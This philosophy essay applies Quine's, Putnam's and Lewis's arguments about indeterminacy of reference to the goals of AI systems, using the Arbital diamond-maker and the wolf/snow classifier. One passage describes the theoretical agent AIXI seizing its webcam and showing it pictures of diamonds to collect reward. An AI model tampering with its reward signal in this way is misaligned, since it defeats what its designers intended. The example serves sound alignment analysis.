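# Indeterminacy of reference, naturalness and the content of an AI's goals

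## What it takes for a goal to have a target

Indeterminacy of reference is the thesis, in the philosophy of language, that no fact settles which thing in the world a word picks out. W. V. O. Quine argued for it from 1960 onwards, and Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke later developed related arguments. David Lewis answered that the world itself narrows the choice, because some properties mark real similarities among things, and these "natural" properties are better candidates for what a word means. The debate began with human speakers, but it applies to any system whose behaviour people explain by what it wants. If an engineer says a machine has the goal of making diamonds, something must determine that the goal's target is diamonds rather than some other class of things.

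The diamond-making machine is a standard example in work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that turns as much of the physical universe as it can into diamond. Diamond looks easy to define, unlike human welfare. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself, which removes other sources of difficulty. The goal still raises difficulties, and anyone who cannot solve them for diamond probably cannot solve them for welfare.

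### Reference, truth conditions and metasemantics

Reference is the relation between a word or internal representation and the thing or property it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines it more narrowly, as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to talk about. The wider definition suits a state inside a machine better, because there may be no speaker who uses that state.

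A term's reference matters because it helps determine whether sentences containing the term are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) describes a theory of reference as pairing each expression with its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences. A name contributes an object, and a predicate such as "is a diamond" contributes a function that returns "true" for any object that is a diamond and "false" for any other object.

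A function that sorts only the things that actually exist is too coarse for goals, because a goal term has to sort possible things too. Suppose, as in an example of Quine's, that all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" then apply to the same animals, although they differ in meaning. The difference matters to an agent that might build an animal with a heart and no kidneys. Similarly, before anyone grew diamonds in a laboratory, "diamond" and "diamond that formed naturally" applied to the same stones, but a machine for manufacturing diamonds would serve only the goal stated with the first term.

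A truth condition is the set of possible situations in which a whole sentence is true or a whole goal is satisfied. An interpretation assigns referents to all the terms of a language or system at once, including "carbon", "bond" and "four", and this assignment determines the truth conditions. A candidate target is anything that "diamond" could refer to, given the facts considered so far.

The claim that "diamond" refers to diamond is semantic. Metasemantics studies what makes such claims true. Lewis warned against confusing the two ("Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist studying table manners, who may describe a community's rules or ask what about the community makes those its rules. The arguments for indeterminacy are metasemantic. Each starts from a set of facts about a speaker or system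 and is meant to show that more than one interpretation fits those facts.

### Three places for a goal term

An AI system's goal term may be in the designers' written specification, the reward or training signal, or a representation inside the trained system, and these may differ.

When a goal is specified in English, the question of what "diamond" refers to is the old question about human words. When it is specified in code, the answer also depends on what the parts of the agent's model refer to. In an example from Arbital, an agent models the world as a collection of tokens for atoms, with the integer 6 marking carbon. The designers write a function that counts type-6 tokens bound to exactly four other type-6 tokens. This function measures diamond only if type-6 tokens stand for carbon atoms. The designers may fail because they don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or because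 they know but can't find diamonds in the agent's model.

A reward signal is a number that a learner receives from an inspector or an instrument, and the question is which property of situations it tracks. Arbital's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions produce its inputs. AIXI can maximise only functions of what it senses. If its designers reward it for pictures of diamonds, it can get a high reward by seizing control of its webcam and showing the webcam pictures of diamonds. During training without this tampering, the signal tracks diamonds and pictures of them equally well.

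The third place, the agent's internal representation, matters most for systems that learn. Nobody writes a goal directly into such a system; training produces the internal states that steer its behaviour. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, someone looks inside an agent's model and finds a category that has an arbitrary serial number and corresponds to diamond. We can examine the specification to judge whether the designers asked for the right thing, and the training signal to see what training favoured. To predict what the finished agent will make, we have to examine the internal representation and how the agent's planning uses it.

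Designers cannot fix an agent's target just by deciding what it is. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a network built to flash a red light at stop signs. A programmer then decides that the light will signal giraffes, but changes nothing in the code. It would be odd to conclude that the system is now a very bad giraffe detector. Similarly, a designer who decides that an agent's diamond category now means ruby does not change what the agent will dig for. If designers' intentions do help to fix the target, they presumably do so by affecting how the agent was built.

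### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Underdetermination is a shortage of evidence. Suppose every stone in training was a colourless diamond, and an inspector finds an internal state that responds to all of them. The state may represent diamond, or only colourless diamond. The inspector cannot yet tell which, but there may well be a fact of the matter, and showing the system a yellow diamond would be a sensible way to look for it.

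Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is no fact about what the goal refers to. An engineer might run every test, read every weight in the network and go through the whole training record, and still find that "diamond" and "momentary stage of a diamond" fit equally well, because wherever there is one there is the other. Nothing makes either reading the correct one if those facts are all that bear on reference, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption.

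The linguist Noam Chomsky challenged this step in Quine's argument. He objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees, so he saw no reason to treat translation differently. In the reply reconstructed by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that translation is underdetermined twice over, because rival translations remain even after we choose a total theory of nature and so settle all the physical facts. He also held that there are no facts about a subject unless the physical facts fix them, so there is no fact about which of the remaining translations is correct.

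This reply depends on how many facts one allows. Quine allowed his translator only the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent in observable circumstances. Someone studying an AI can also use its weights, activations and training data, so a Quinean argument about the AI has to show that these leave the choice open as well. Indeterminacy may also be partial. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* defends the view that it comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

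Ordinary vagueness differs from Quine's indeterminacy. If two bonded carbon atoms are pulled slowly apart, there is no exact distance at which the bond stops being a bond, so the count of diamond atoms has borderline cases. Some philosophers treat vagueness as a mild indeterminacy and others as a kind of ignorance, but the rival ways of drawing the line give different results only in borderline cases, and the same result for every stone in a jeweller's window. Quine's indeterminacy applies even to those stones, because "diamond" could refer to a stone or to a momentary stage of a stone, which are different sorts of thing.

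### Single words and whole goals

Quine had two arguments for indeterminacy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument about individual terms doesn't affect whether whole sentences are true or false. But his argument about whole sentences implies that the same sentence can be true under one translation and false under another.

If "diamond" referred to undetached parts of diamonds, "There is a diamond in the box" would still be true in the same situations, since any box with a diamond in it also contains diamond parts. But a box with one diamond contains many such parts, so "There is exactly one diamond in the box" would change from true to false if only "diamond" were reinterpreted. Quine's remedy was to reinterpret other words too. If "is the same as" now means "is part of the same diamond as", two parts of one diamond count as one, and the sentence stays true.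 Permutation arguments extend this kind of compensation to a whole language.

For an agent the upshot is easiest to see in symbols. Let *w* range over possible situations, and let *u*(*w*) be a number that is higher the better the situation satisfies the goal. Let *P*(*w* | *a*) be the probability that action *a* leads to *w*. On the usual model of rational choice, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value:

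EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *a*) × *u*(*w*), summed over all situations *w*.

The formula contains only situations and numbers, not words. Suppose that interpretation *I* assigns stones to "diamond", while interpretation *J* assigns undetached parts of stones and makes all the compensating changes. Then "the number of diamonds is *n*" holds in the same situations under both, *u* is the same function, and every action keeps its expected value, so the agent acts identically. Indeterminacy that affects only what words refer to therefore does not affect a goal understood as a ranking of possible situations.

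A goal can lack a definite target when the truth condition of the whole goal is open. Carbon-14 atoms have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 atoms and form the same chemical bonds. If the designers fixed the agent's goal without thinking about neutrons, they may have left it open whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Suppose there are a million carbon-14 atoms, each bonded to four others, and no other diamond. Then *u* is 1,000,000 if all carbon counts and zero if only carbon-12 does. An agent with a stock of carbon-14 would build crystals on the first reading and leave the stock alone on the second. The machine will do one or the other, but if nothing favours either reading, neither outcome counts as the agent's success or as its mistake. Arbital treats the choice between readings as a question of values, like deciding how far chimpanzees fall under "person".

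The model idealises by taking the situations as given. A real agent ranks them as its world model describes them, and if that world model changes, two readings that had always agreed may diverge.

This distinction shows how far to agree with Alfred, a sceptic whom Cappelen and Dever invent for a dialogue. Alfred thinks that talk of meaning in AI is dispensable. He wants a self-driving car that does not hit pedestrians, and does not care whether its beeps mean "pedestrian". He may be right about the reference of single internal terms, if it makes no difference to the car's behaviour. But he also wants the car to take him to the right place, and the philosopher in the dialogue points out that the passenger must then be able to put the car into a state that corresponds to one destination rather than another. Alfred therefore still needs the goal as a whole to have the right truth condition.

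### What might fix the target

Philosophers have mainly appealed to four kinds of fact to explain what fixes reference. On use-based accounts, a term refers to whatever makes best sense of how its users apply it, reason with it and rely on what others say with it. On causal accounts, such as Kripke's account of names, a term refers to whatever stands at the origin of the chain of uses that leads to the present one. On accounts based on the mind's internal structure, what a representation refers to depends on its role in the system that contains it. On accounts based on naturalness, such as Lewis's, a term refers to the more natural candidate when candidates fit equally well, or nearly so. Many theories appeal to more than one of these kinds of fact.

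Engineers can inspect a machine's internal structure, so it is the obvious place to start, but structure alone leaves much undecided about what the machine's states represent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses the example of an AND-gate, a device whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The two values may stand for on and off, bright and dim, or high and low voltage, and the pattern of inputs and outputs does not determine which. A match between inner states and the world is better evidence, but not conclusive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found orderly representations of space and time inside Llama-2, a family of language models, but cautions that such a mapping does not prove representation. Models of different design can share a similar internal geometry while responding to different properties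 of their input.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should look for the source of an AI's content outside the machine, in its relations to people, practices and surroundings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, but she can't find the answer in the network's roughly 150,000 connections. A banknote's value also comes from such outside relations, and they compare looking for content in the weights to looking for that value in the note's molecules. However, existing theories of these relations were built for humans. A person's visual experience may represent a snake partly because snakes threatened that person's ancestors, and no AI has such an ancestry. The theories therefore need to be restated in more general terms before we can apply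 them to a diamond maker.

Generalising may not be enough, because an AI might sort the world into categories that no human word expresses, as Cappelen and Dever argue in a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They add that the facts that fix what its terms refer to might differ from those that fix what human words refer to. Perhaps what the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. But the facts must help explain why a statement is true in some situations and false in others. The position of a pet rock's quartz crystals could not explain this, so Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that the rock says it is snowing because of where its crystals lie. This matters for alignment because designers cannot give a machine Isaac Asimov's rule against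 harming humans if it has no concept of harm, although they may be able to find a suitably related concept that it does have.

Whether present systems refer to anything at all is in dispute. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues for the conclusion in its title. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those that developers have adjusted using human feedback, do have internal states with their own meaning, because those states stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. Models might also inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that inheritance may connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but finds that this does not explain what internal organisation lets the inherited reference guide the model's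 behaviour. This is a serious gap for goals, because an agent could inherit the word "diamond" and use it faultlessly in conversation while the state that steers its digging refers to something else.

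## Quine's inscrutability of reference and the permutation argument

Quine's argument that the reference of individual terms is inscrutable has two versions. The better-known one concerns a single word of an unknown language, "gavagai". The other uses what he called proxy functions to reinterpret the entire vocabulary of a language, even our own. The two versions rest on different assumptions, so a theory of reference that answers one may not answer the other.

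### Gavagai

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word out in various circumstances and notes when speakers assent and when they dissent. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, as Quine defined it, consists of the stimulations that would prompt assent together with those that would prompt dissent. Suppose that "Gavagai", as a one-word sentence, has the same stimulus meaning as the English "Rabbit". The linguist may then translate the sentence as "Lo, a rabbit". Quine argued from four premises that sameness of stimulus meaning does not imply that the word "gavagai" is true of rabbits.

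1. The only facts that bear on what the speakers mean are their dispositions to assent and dissent in observable circumstances.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief temporal stage of a rabbit, and there are undetached parts of a rabbit. Speakers whose word applied to the stages, or to the parts, would assent to "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions.
3. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it and to a part of it.
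4. Questions such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help, but the linguist can ask them only after translating the speakers' words for "same", "one" and "two". Rival translations of those words can cancel the difference between rabbits, stages and parts.

So nothing settles which of these things "gavagai" is true of. Quine added that "gavagai" might instead name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or rabbithood, an abstract universal. On either reading, it would not even be a general term like "rabbit".

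People most often resist the fourth premise because they think we can find out what a person, or even an animal, counts as the same thing. Quine agreed that we can find out what a creature treats as similar, by training it to respond to one stimulus and seeing which others set off the response. But similarity differs from numerical identity. If the linguist points first to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, the linguist has pointed twice at one rabbit and also pointed at two rabbit parts. No test of similarity shows whether the speaker's word for "same" is about the rabbit or its parts.

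Quine later gave an example from a real language. The Japanese phrase for five oxen consists of a numeral, a classifier (a word that marks the kind of thing being counted) and a word for oxen. We can group the classifier with the numeral, as a special form of "five" for counting animals, and then the last word is true of each ox. Or we can group it with the last word, which then refers to cattle in bulk, so that the two together mean "head of cattle". Either way, the whole phrase translates as "five oxen".

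The first premise is behaviourist. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine argued that a linguist has no choice about being a behaviourist, because each of us learns language by observing what other people say and do and by having them correct us. An engineer who can read a network's activations need not rely on behaviour alone, but the second premise still applies, because an activation that rises whenever a rabbit is in view also rises whenever a rabbit stage is.

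### Proxy functions

In the lecture "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine turned from single words to whole theories. A proxy function is an explicit rule that pairs each object a theory is about with another object, its proxy, and never gives two objects the same proxy. We then reinterpret every predicate so that it is true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine's example is a cat called Tabitha, whose proxy is the whole cosmos minus Tabitha. "Tabitha" now refers to that remainder, and "is a cat" is true of anything that consists of the cosmos minus a cat.

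For Quine, the evidence for a theory consists of the sensory stimulations that prompt people to accept its observation sentences, plus the logical links between those sentences and the rest. Reinterpreting the theory's terms as referring to proxies doesn't change the wording of its sentences, so people go on accepting the same sentences on the same occasions, and the logical links stay in place. If only these facts could settle what the theory is about, nothing settles it. Quine thought it would be pointless to replace ordinary bodies with proxies such as cosmic remainders, and claimed only that one could.

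The formal version in general use pairs objects within a single domain. Let *D* be the set of things that a language is about, and let *f* be a permutation of *D*, which is a one-to-one map from *D* onto itself. Suppose interpretation *I* gives the words their ordinary referents. Define a second interpretation *J* in this way:

- if a name refers to *a* under *I*, it refers to *f*(*a*) under *J*;
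- a predicate is true of *f*(*x*) under *J* exactly when it is true of *x* under *I*;
- a relation word holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) under *J* exactly when it holds between *x* and *y* under *I*.

A simple sentence "*n* is *P*", where the name *n* refers to *a* under *I*, is true under *J* if and only if *P* is true of *f*(*a*) under *J*. By the second clause, that holds if and only if *P* is true of *a* under *I*, which is the condition for the sentence to be true under *I*. The map has to be one-to-one because otherwise another object might share the proxy *f*(*a*), and *P* could be true of *f*(*a*) under *J* because it is true of that object under *I*, even if it is not true of *a*.

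The remaining sentences keep their truth values by induction. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed. "Something is *P*" keeps its truth value because *P* is true of something under *J* just when it is true of something under *I*. "Everything is *P*" keeps its truth value because every object in *D* is the proxy of some object. Even "is the same as" can keep its ordinary meaning, since *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) are the same object just when *a* and *b* are. By contrast, reading "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" required a new meaning for "same".

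Suppose a domain contains just three things: a diamond named Star, a ruby named Rose and a coin named Penny. The ruby is heavier than the coin, and the coin is heavier than the diamond. Let *f* send the diamond to the ruby, the ruby to the coin and the coin to the diamond.

| Expression | Under *I* | Under *J* |
|---|---|---|
| "Star" | the diamond | the ruby |
| "Rose" | the ruby | the coin |
| "Penny" | the coin | the diamond |
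| "is a diamond" | true of the diamond | true of the ruby |
| "is a stone" | true of the diamond and the ruby | true of the ruby and the coin |
| "is heavier than" | ruby–coin, ruby–diamond, coin–diamond | coin–diamond, coin–ruby, diamond–ruby |

"Star is a diamond" is true under *I* because "Star" refers to the diamond. It is also true under *J*, where "Star" refers to the ruby and "is a diamond" is true of the ruby. "Penny is a stone" is false under *I*, and it is false under *J* because "Penny" now refers to the diamond, which is not among the things that "is a stone" is true of. "Rose is heavier than Star" stays true because the pair coin–ruby is on the list for "is heavier than" under *J*. "Every diamond is a stone" and "Exactly one thing is not a stone" are true under both, though the exception in the second sentence is the coin under *I* and the diamond under *J*. The proof shows that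 any other sentence we can build from this vocabulary, however long, also has the same truth value under *I* and *J*.

### From truth values to truth conditions

The example shows that a permutation preserves which sentences are true in the actual world. But a goal also has to divide possible situations into those that satisfy it and those that don't. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed how to extend the result to possible situations, using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". He divided the situations into three cases and let what "cat" and "mat" apply to depend on the case, while "on" kept its ordinary meaning.

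| Case | "cat" applies to | "mat" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on some mat, and some cherry is on some tree | cherries | trees |
| Some cat is on some mat, and no cherry is on any tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on any mat | cherries | quarks |

The reinterpreted sentence is true in the first case because a cherry is on a tree, and in the second because a cat is on a mat. It is false in the third, since no cherry is on a quark, and the original sentence is false there too. So the two versions are true in the same possible situations. The actual world belongs to the first case, so "cat" actually refers to cherries under the reinterpretation. Changing only these two words would change the truth values of other sentences, such as "Some cat is asleep", so Putnam gave a general construction that adjusts the whole vocabulary in every possible situation.

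The new meanings look contrived because we need a list of cases to define them. But someone who had grown up with them would need a similar list to define our "cat" in their own terms. Putnam took this symmetry to show that we cannot rule out the new meanings just because they are complicated in our language. Lewis tried to use naturalness to say what is wrong with them without relying on anyone's language.

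The permutation construction preserves a sentence's truth conditions, understood as the set of possible situations in which it is true. But if meanings have parts, so that the meaning of "Tabitha is asleep" contains Tabitha herself, a permutation that replaces her with something else changes the meaning. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, counts theories with structured meanings of this kind among the settings where the permutation argument fails. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, makes the related point that much of the literature assumes that an assignment of referents yields an acceptable translation of each whole sentence. "The cosmos minus Tabitha is the remainder left by something asleep" is true just when Tabitha is asleep, but it takes further argument to show that it is a good translation of "Tabitha is asleep". For goals,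 understood as rankings of situations, preserving truth conditions is usually enough.

### What a causal theory blocks

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the permutation argument works only against interpretationism, the view that we start with facts about whole sentences and words refer to whatever the best theory of those facts assigns to them. Williams uses the simplest permutation, which swaps a person called Billy with the Taj Mahal and leaves everything else alone. If a theory only has to get whole sentences right, the swapped interpretation does as well as the ordinary one.

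A causal theory imposes a condition on each word separately. Billy's parents named him, other people picked up the name from them, and the Taj Mahal played no part in this history. The swapped interpretation therefore fails, even though it gives every sentence the right truth value. Putnam replied that a defender of the causal theory states it in words, including the word "cause", and that we can permute those words as well. This reply is part of his wider argument that an ideal theory could not be false. Williams rejects attempts to extend the permutation argument in this way. I think he is right, because on the causal theory the causal history itself fixes the reference of "Billy", whatever words we use to describe it.

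The gavagai argument is harder to stop in this way, and Williams allows that it arguably threatens a causal theory too. When a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai", a stage of the rabbit and the parts of its surface that reflect light into the speaker's eyes also help cause the utterance. The causal theorist therefore needs some further fact to pick out the whole, enduring animal.

### Evans's objection

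Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), looked for that further fact in the way speakers combine predicates. Suppose speakers see a brown rabbit with a white tail, and assent to "Gavagai" but dissent from "White gavagai". If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts, and "white" of white things, they should assent to "White gavagai" too, because the tail is a white undetached rabbit part. Their dissent makes sense if "gavagai" is true of whole rabbits.

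A defender of Quine might reinterpret "white" as true only of parts of white rabbits and of white things unrelated to rabbits. But speakers who reject "White gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white tail presumably assent to "White tail". The tail is a rabbit part, so "white" must be false of it for "White gavagai" to be false, but true of it for "White tail" to be true. No single set of things can therefore be what "white" is true of, if "tail" keeps its ordinary meaning and the two words combine in the ordinary way.

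The defender's better reply is to change the rule of combination so that "white" followed by a noun is true of a part just when the whole that the noun indicates is white. "White gavagai" is then true of parts of white rabbits, and "white tail" of parts of white tails. This rule is less odd than it sounds, since what some English adjectives apply to already depends on the noun. A large mouse, for example, is not a large animal. Evans's supporters can answer that the ordinary interpretation explains the same pattern of assent more simply. That is a good reason to prefer it as an explanation, but it settles what the speakers mean only if simplicity helps to determine reference, which Quine's first premise rules out.

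Rabbit stages are a harder case for Evans. A stage of a white rabbit is itself white, so "white" does not distinguish rabbits from their stages. Temporal words such as "old" seem to distinguish them, because no momentary stage is old. But some philosophers hold that ordinary things are momentary stages, and that a stage counts as old because of its relations to earlier ones. Williams re-examines Evans's cases using this theory and its rival, on which a rabbit is a "worm" extended through time. If the stage theory is a serious account of what rabbits are, one cannot dismiss stages as a contrived interpretation of "rabbit".

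Evans's objection does not apply to permutations. Under *J*, "white" and "gavagai" are both true of *f*(*x*) exactly when *x* is a white rabbit, so the words combine as they did before. The causal theory and Evans's objection therefore address different reinterpretations. Someone who accepts both has an answer to permutations and a fair answer to undetached parts, and the main remaining problem is stages.

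### Quine's appeal to a home language

Quine argued in *Pursuit of Truth* that we can say what our own words refer to even if reference is inscrutable, because reference makes sense relative to a manual of translation. To say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is to choose a manual that translates it as "rabbit". Within our own language we normally translate each word as itself, and then "rabbit" refers to rabbits, "whatever *they* are".

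This restores ordinary talk about reference, but it does not explain what makes it correct. The home language is a language too, so whatever made the foreign words inscrutable also applies to its words. Everyone can agree that "'Billy' refers to Billy" is true. Williams points out that an interpretationist can easily secure this, but that it is irrelevant to the philosophical claim, because "refers" is one more word that a permutation can reinterpret. In a 1979 paper, Donald Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable but denied that it becomes determinate relative to something else. *La inescrutabilidad de la referencia y su carácter restrictivo en la formulación* (González Hernández, 2024) sets out this disagreement.

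On Quine's view, a machine's internal state would refer to diamonds under one translation manual and to cosmic remainders under another, and both manuals would be acceptable if they fit everything the machine does. Accepting this creates problems of its own, but it need not worry someone who only wants to know what the machine will bring about.

### One scheme or two

We can add a safe to the example of the diamond, the ruby and the coin, with room for only one of them. An agent's goal is that a diamond is in the safe. On the ordinary interpretation, only the situation with the diamond in the safe satisfies this goal.

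If we now permute the whole vocabulary, "is a diamond" is true of the ruby. "Is in the safe" is also true of the ruby when the diamond is in the safe, because the ruby is the diamond's proxy. So "A diamond is in the safe" is true in that situation and in neither of the others. The agent has the same reason as before to put the diamond in the safe, and we have only redescribed what it is doing.

The result changes if we interpret the goal term under *J* and the world model under *I*. "Is a diamond" is then true of the ruby, while "is in the safe" is true of whatever is really in the safe. Only the situation with the ruby in the safe satisfies the goal, so an agent pursuing that goal would leave the diamond outside.

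An interpreter cannot create a mismatch between an agent's goal and its world model by choosing a different scheme, because the choice does not alter the machine. If the goal and the world model use the same internal symbol for diamonds, and that symbol guides the agent's sensors and gripper in the usual way, the agent will put the diamond in the safe. Mismatches arise when the physical connection between the two parts is wrong. Suppose engineers update the world model of Arbital's atom-counting agent so that 6 marks silicon instead of carbon, but forget to update the counting function. The agent will then pursue the wrong crystals. Transferring a goal between systems by automatically translating one model's representations into another's carries the same risk. These faults are serious, but an engineer can look for them, and they would exist even if every word had a definite referent.

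Quine's other candidates can also make a practical difference if we hold part of the language fixed. Suppose an agent's goal is to have as many diamonds as possible. If "diamond" refers to year-long stages of diamonds, and we adjust the words for counting to match, nothing changes. But if we count the stages as separate things, ten diamonds that each last one year score 10, and one diamond that lasts a hundred years scores 100. An agent that counted stages would prefer the one diamond, whereas an agent that counted whole diamonds would prefer the ten. Designers make a similar choice when they decide whether to reward an agent once for each diamond it makes or at every time step for each diamond that exists. Even if the word "diamond" leaves this choice open, the code that does the counting will normally settle it.

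### Gavagai in AI research

AI researchers have mostly used Quine's example to warn that two speakers can share words without sharing meanings. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. They use "gavagai" to argue that a chatbot's fluent English does not show that it means what we mean by the same words. They think a shared conceptual structure should count as evidence of mutual understanding instead.

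The warning is sensible, but the remedy does not answer Quine's argument. A permutation preserves every structural relation among a system's terms, so the argument would still apply to two systems with identical conceptual structures. Rane and colleagues also recommend tying words to sensory experience and letting people and machines correct each other through interaction. These proposals are more relevant because they add causal links to the world and could expose misunderstandings.

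In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024, in English 2026) goes further and says that machines themselves face the inscrutability of reference. His example, which Rane and colleagues also use, is an image classifier for which the word "wolf" came to designate snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. He concludes that we can hope to interpret such systems partially, but never to make them completely transparent.

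The classifier comes from an experiment by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately made it bad by training it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

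To test whether people would notice, the researchers showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of the classifier's predictions, including two mistakes: a wolf without snow that it had labelled a husky, and a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then used a method called LIME to show them which regions of each picture had most influenced the prediction. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

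This is a case of underdetermination, and it differs from "gavagai" in the way that matters most for goals. No photograph could show a rabbit without a rabbit stage, but photographs of wolves on grass are easy to find, and the classifier gets them wrong. An agent that used this classifier to find wolves would look for snow. More pictures can also narrow the candidates, for instance by separating snow from pale sand. But pictures alone cannot settle whether the classifier's label "wolf" means snow, which would make its answer about the husky correct, or wolf, which would make that answer a mistake.

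## Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Hilary Putnam's model-theoretic argument, set out in "Realism and Reason" (1977) and "Models and Reality" (1980), takes the sentences that someone accepts and constructs an interpretation on which all of them are true. Because the argument does not start from an existing interpretation, it can make false sentences true. A permutation cannot do this, since it turns one interpretation of a language into another without changing the truth value of any sentence. Putnam's opponent was the metaphysical realist, who holds that the world is as it is whatever we think, so that even the best theory we could ever have might be false.

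### The argument step by step

The argument uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "some", "every" and "is the same as". A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes every sentence of the theory true.

1. An ideal theory would pass every test that anyone could ever carry out, and would be as simple and plausible as a theory can be. Such a theory is consistent.
2. Every consistent first-order theory has a model.
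3. The ideal theory says that there are infinitely many things, and a theory of that kind has models of every infinite size. So if the world contains infinitely many things, the theory has a model with exactly as many objects as the world.
4. Pair each object in that model with one thing in the world, and let each predicate be true of the things whose partners it is true of in the model. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.
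5. This interpretation fits everything that speakers accept and every test they could make, and no other facts settle reference.
6. So the ideal theory is true on an interpretation as good as any other, and the realist cannot explain what it would be for it to be false.

The second premise is the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. It implies that if a theory is consistent, meaning that no proof from its sentences ends in a contradiction, then there are objects for it to be true of. A later proof by Leon Henkin makes these objects out of words. For every description in the language, we add a new name and stipulate that if anything fits the description, the thing with that name does. We then go through all the sentences of the enlarged language and add either each sentence or its negation, keeping the theory consistent. The names then serve as the objects, and two names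 count as one object if the enlarged theory contains the sentence that they name the same thing. "Is a diamond" is true of a name just when the enlarged theory contains the sentence that applies "is a diamond" to it. If the original theory left a question open, we could have added either answer, and the two choices lead to different models.

The third premise rests on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. *The model-theoretic argument*, by Gila Sher, discusses a version in which any first-order theory that has a model has a countable one, whose objects could be put in a possibly endless list. A companion result is that any theory with an infinite model has larger models of every infinite size. The countable models are surprising because set theory proves that some sets are uncountable. If set theory has a model, it has a countable one, in which "is uncountable" is true of sets with only countably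 many members. This is possible because the list that would count a set's members is not among the model's objects. Putnam concluded that accepting the theory does not settle what "uncountable" refers to. Sher points out that this depends on which words we hold fixed. If we treat "is a member of" as a logical word with a fixed meaning, like "is the same as", set theory no longer has countable models.

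### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point in 1928. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning that we know how its parts are related in the abstract, but not what the parts or the relations are.

Newman objected that if we know only that some relation puts three unperceived things in order, we know only that there are three things. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, then the pairs pebble–cloud, cloud–spoon and pebble–spoon make up a relation that orders a pebble, a cloud and a spoon, and any other three things can be ordered in the same way. The same is true of more complicated structures, so purely structural knowledge amounts to knowing how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter. Newman also considered counting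 only "important" relations, but he thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world. Lewis's appeal to naturalness is close to the proposal Newman dismissed.

David Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, uses Newman's objection to explain how Putnam's argument refutes global descriptivism, the view that every non-logical word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. If this view were true, we could replace every non-logical word with "something" and lose nothing that fixes reference. The resulting description would require only that there be things and properties arranged in a certain pattern, and almost any large enough world contains those. Some words must therefore get their referents in another way.

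### Why whole sentences are affected

The earlier example of the safe shows how Putnam's construction differs from a permutation. Suppose the world contains only the diamond, the ruby and the coin, and that an agent accepts three sentences: there are exactly three things, exactly one thing is in the safe, and a diamond is in the safe. But someone has tricked the agent, and the safe holds the coin. The third sentence is false on the ordinary interpretation, and it stays false under every permutation of the whole vocabulary.

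But the three sentences are consistent, so they have a model. Let its objects be 1, 2 and 3, and let object 1 be the only diamond and the only thing in the safe. If we pair object 1 with the coin, "is in the safe" applies to the coin, as it ordinarily does, and so does "is a diamond". Under this interpretation, the agent's theory is true and its goal of having a diamond in the safe is satisfied. The construction would have failed only if the agent had been wrong about how many things there are.

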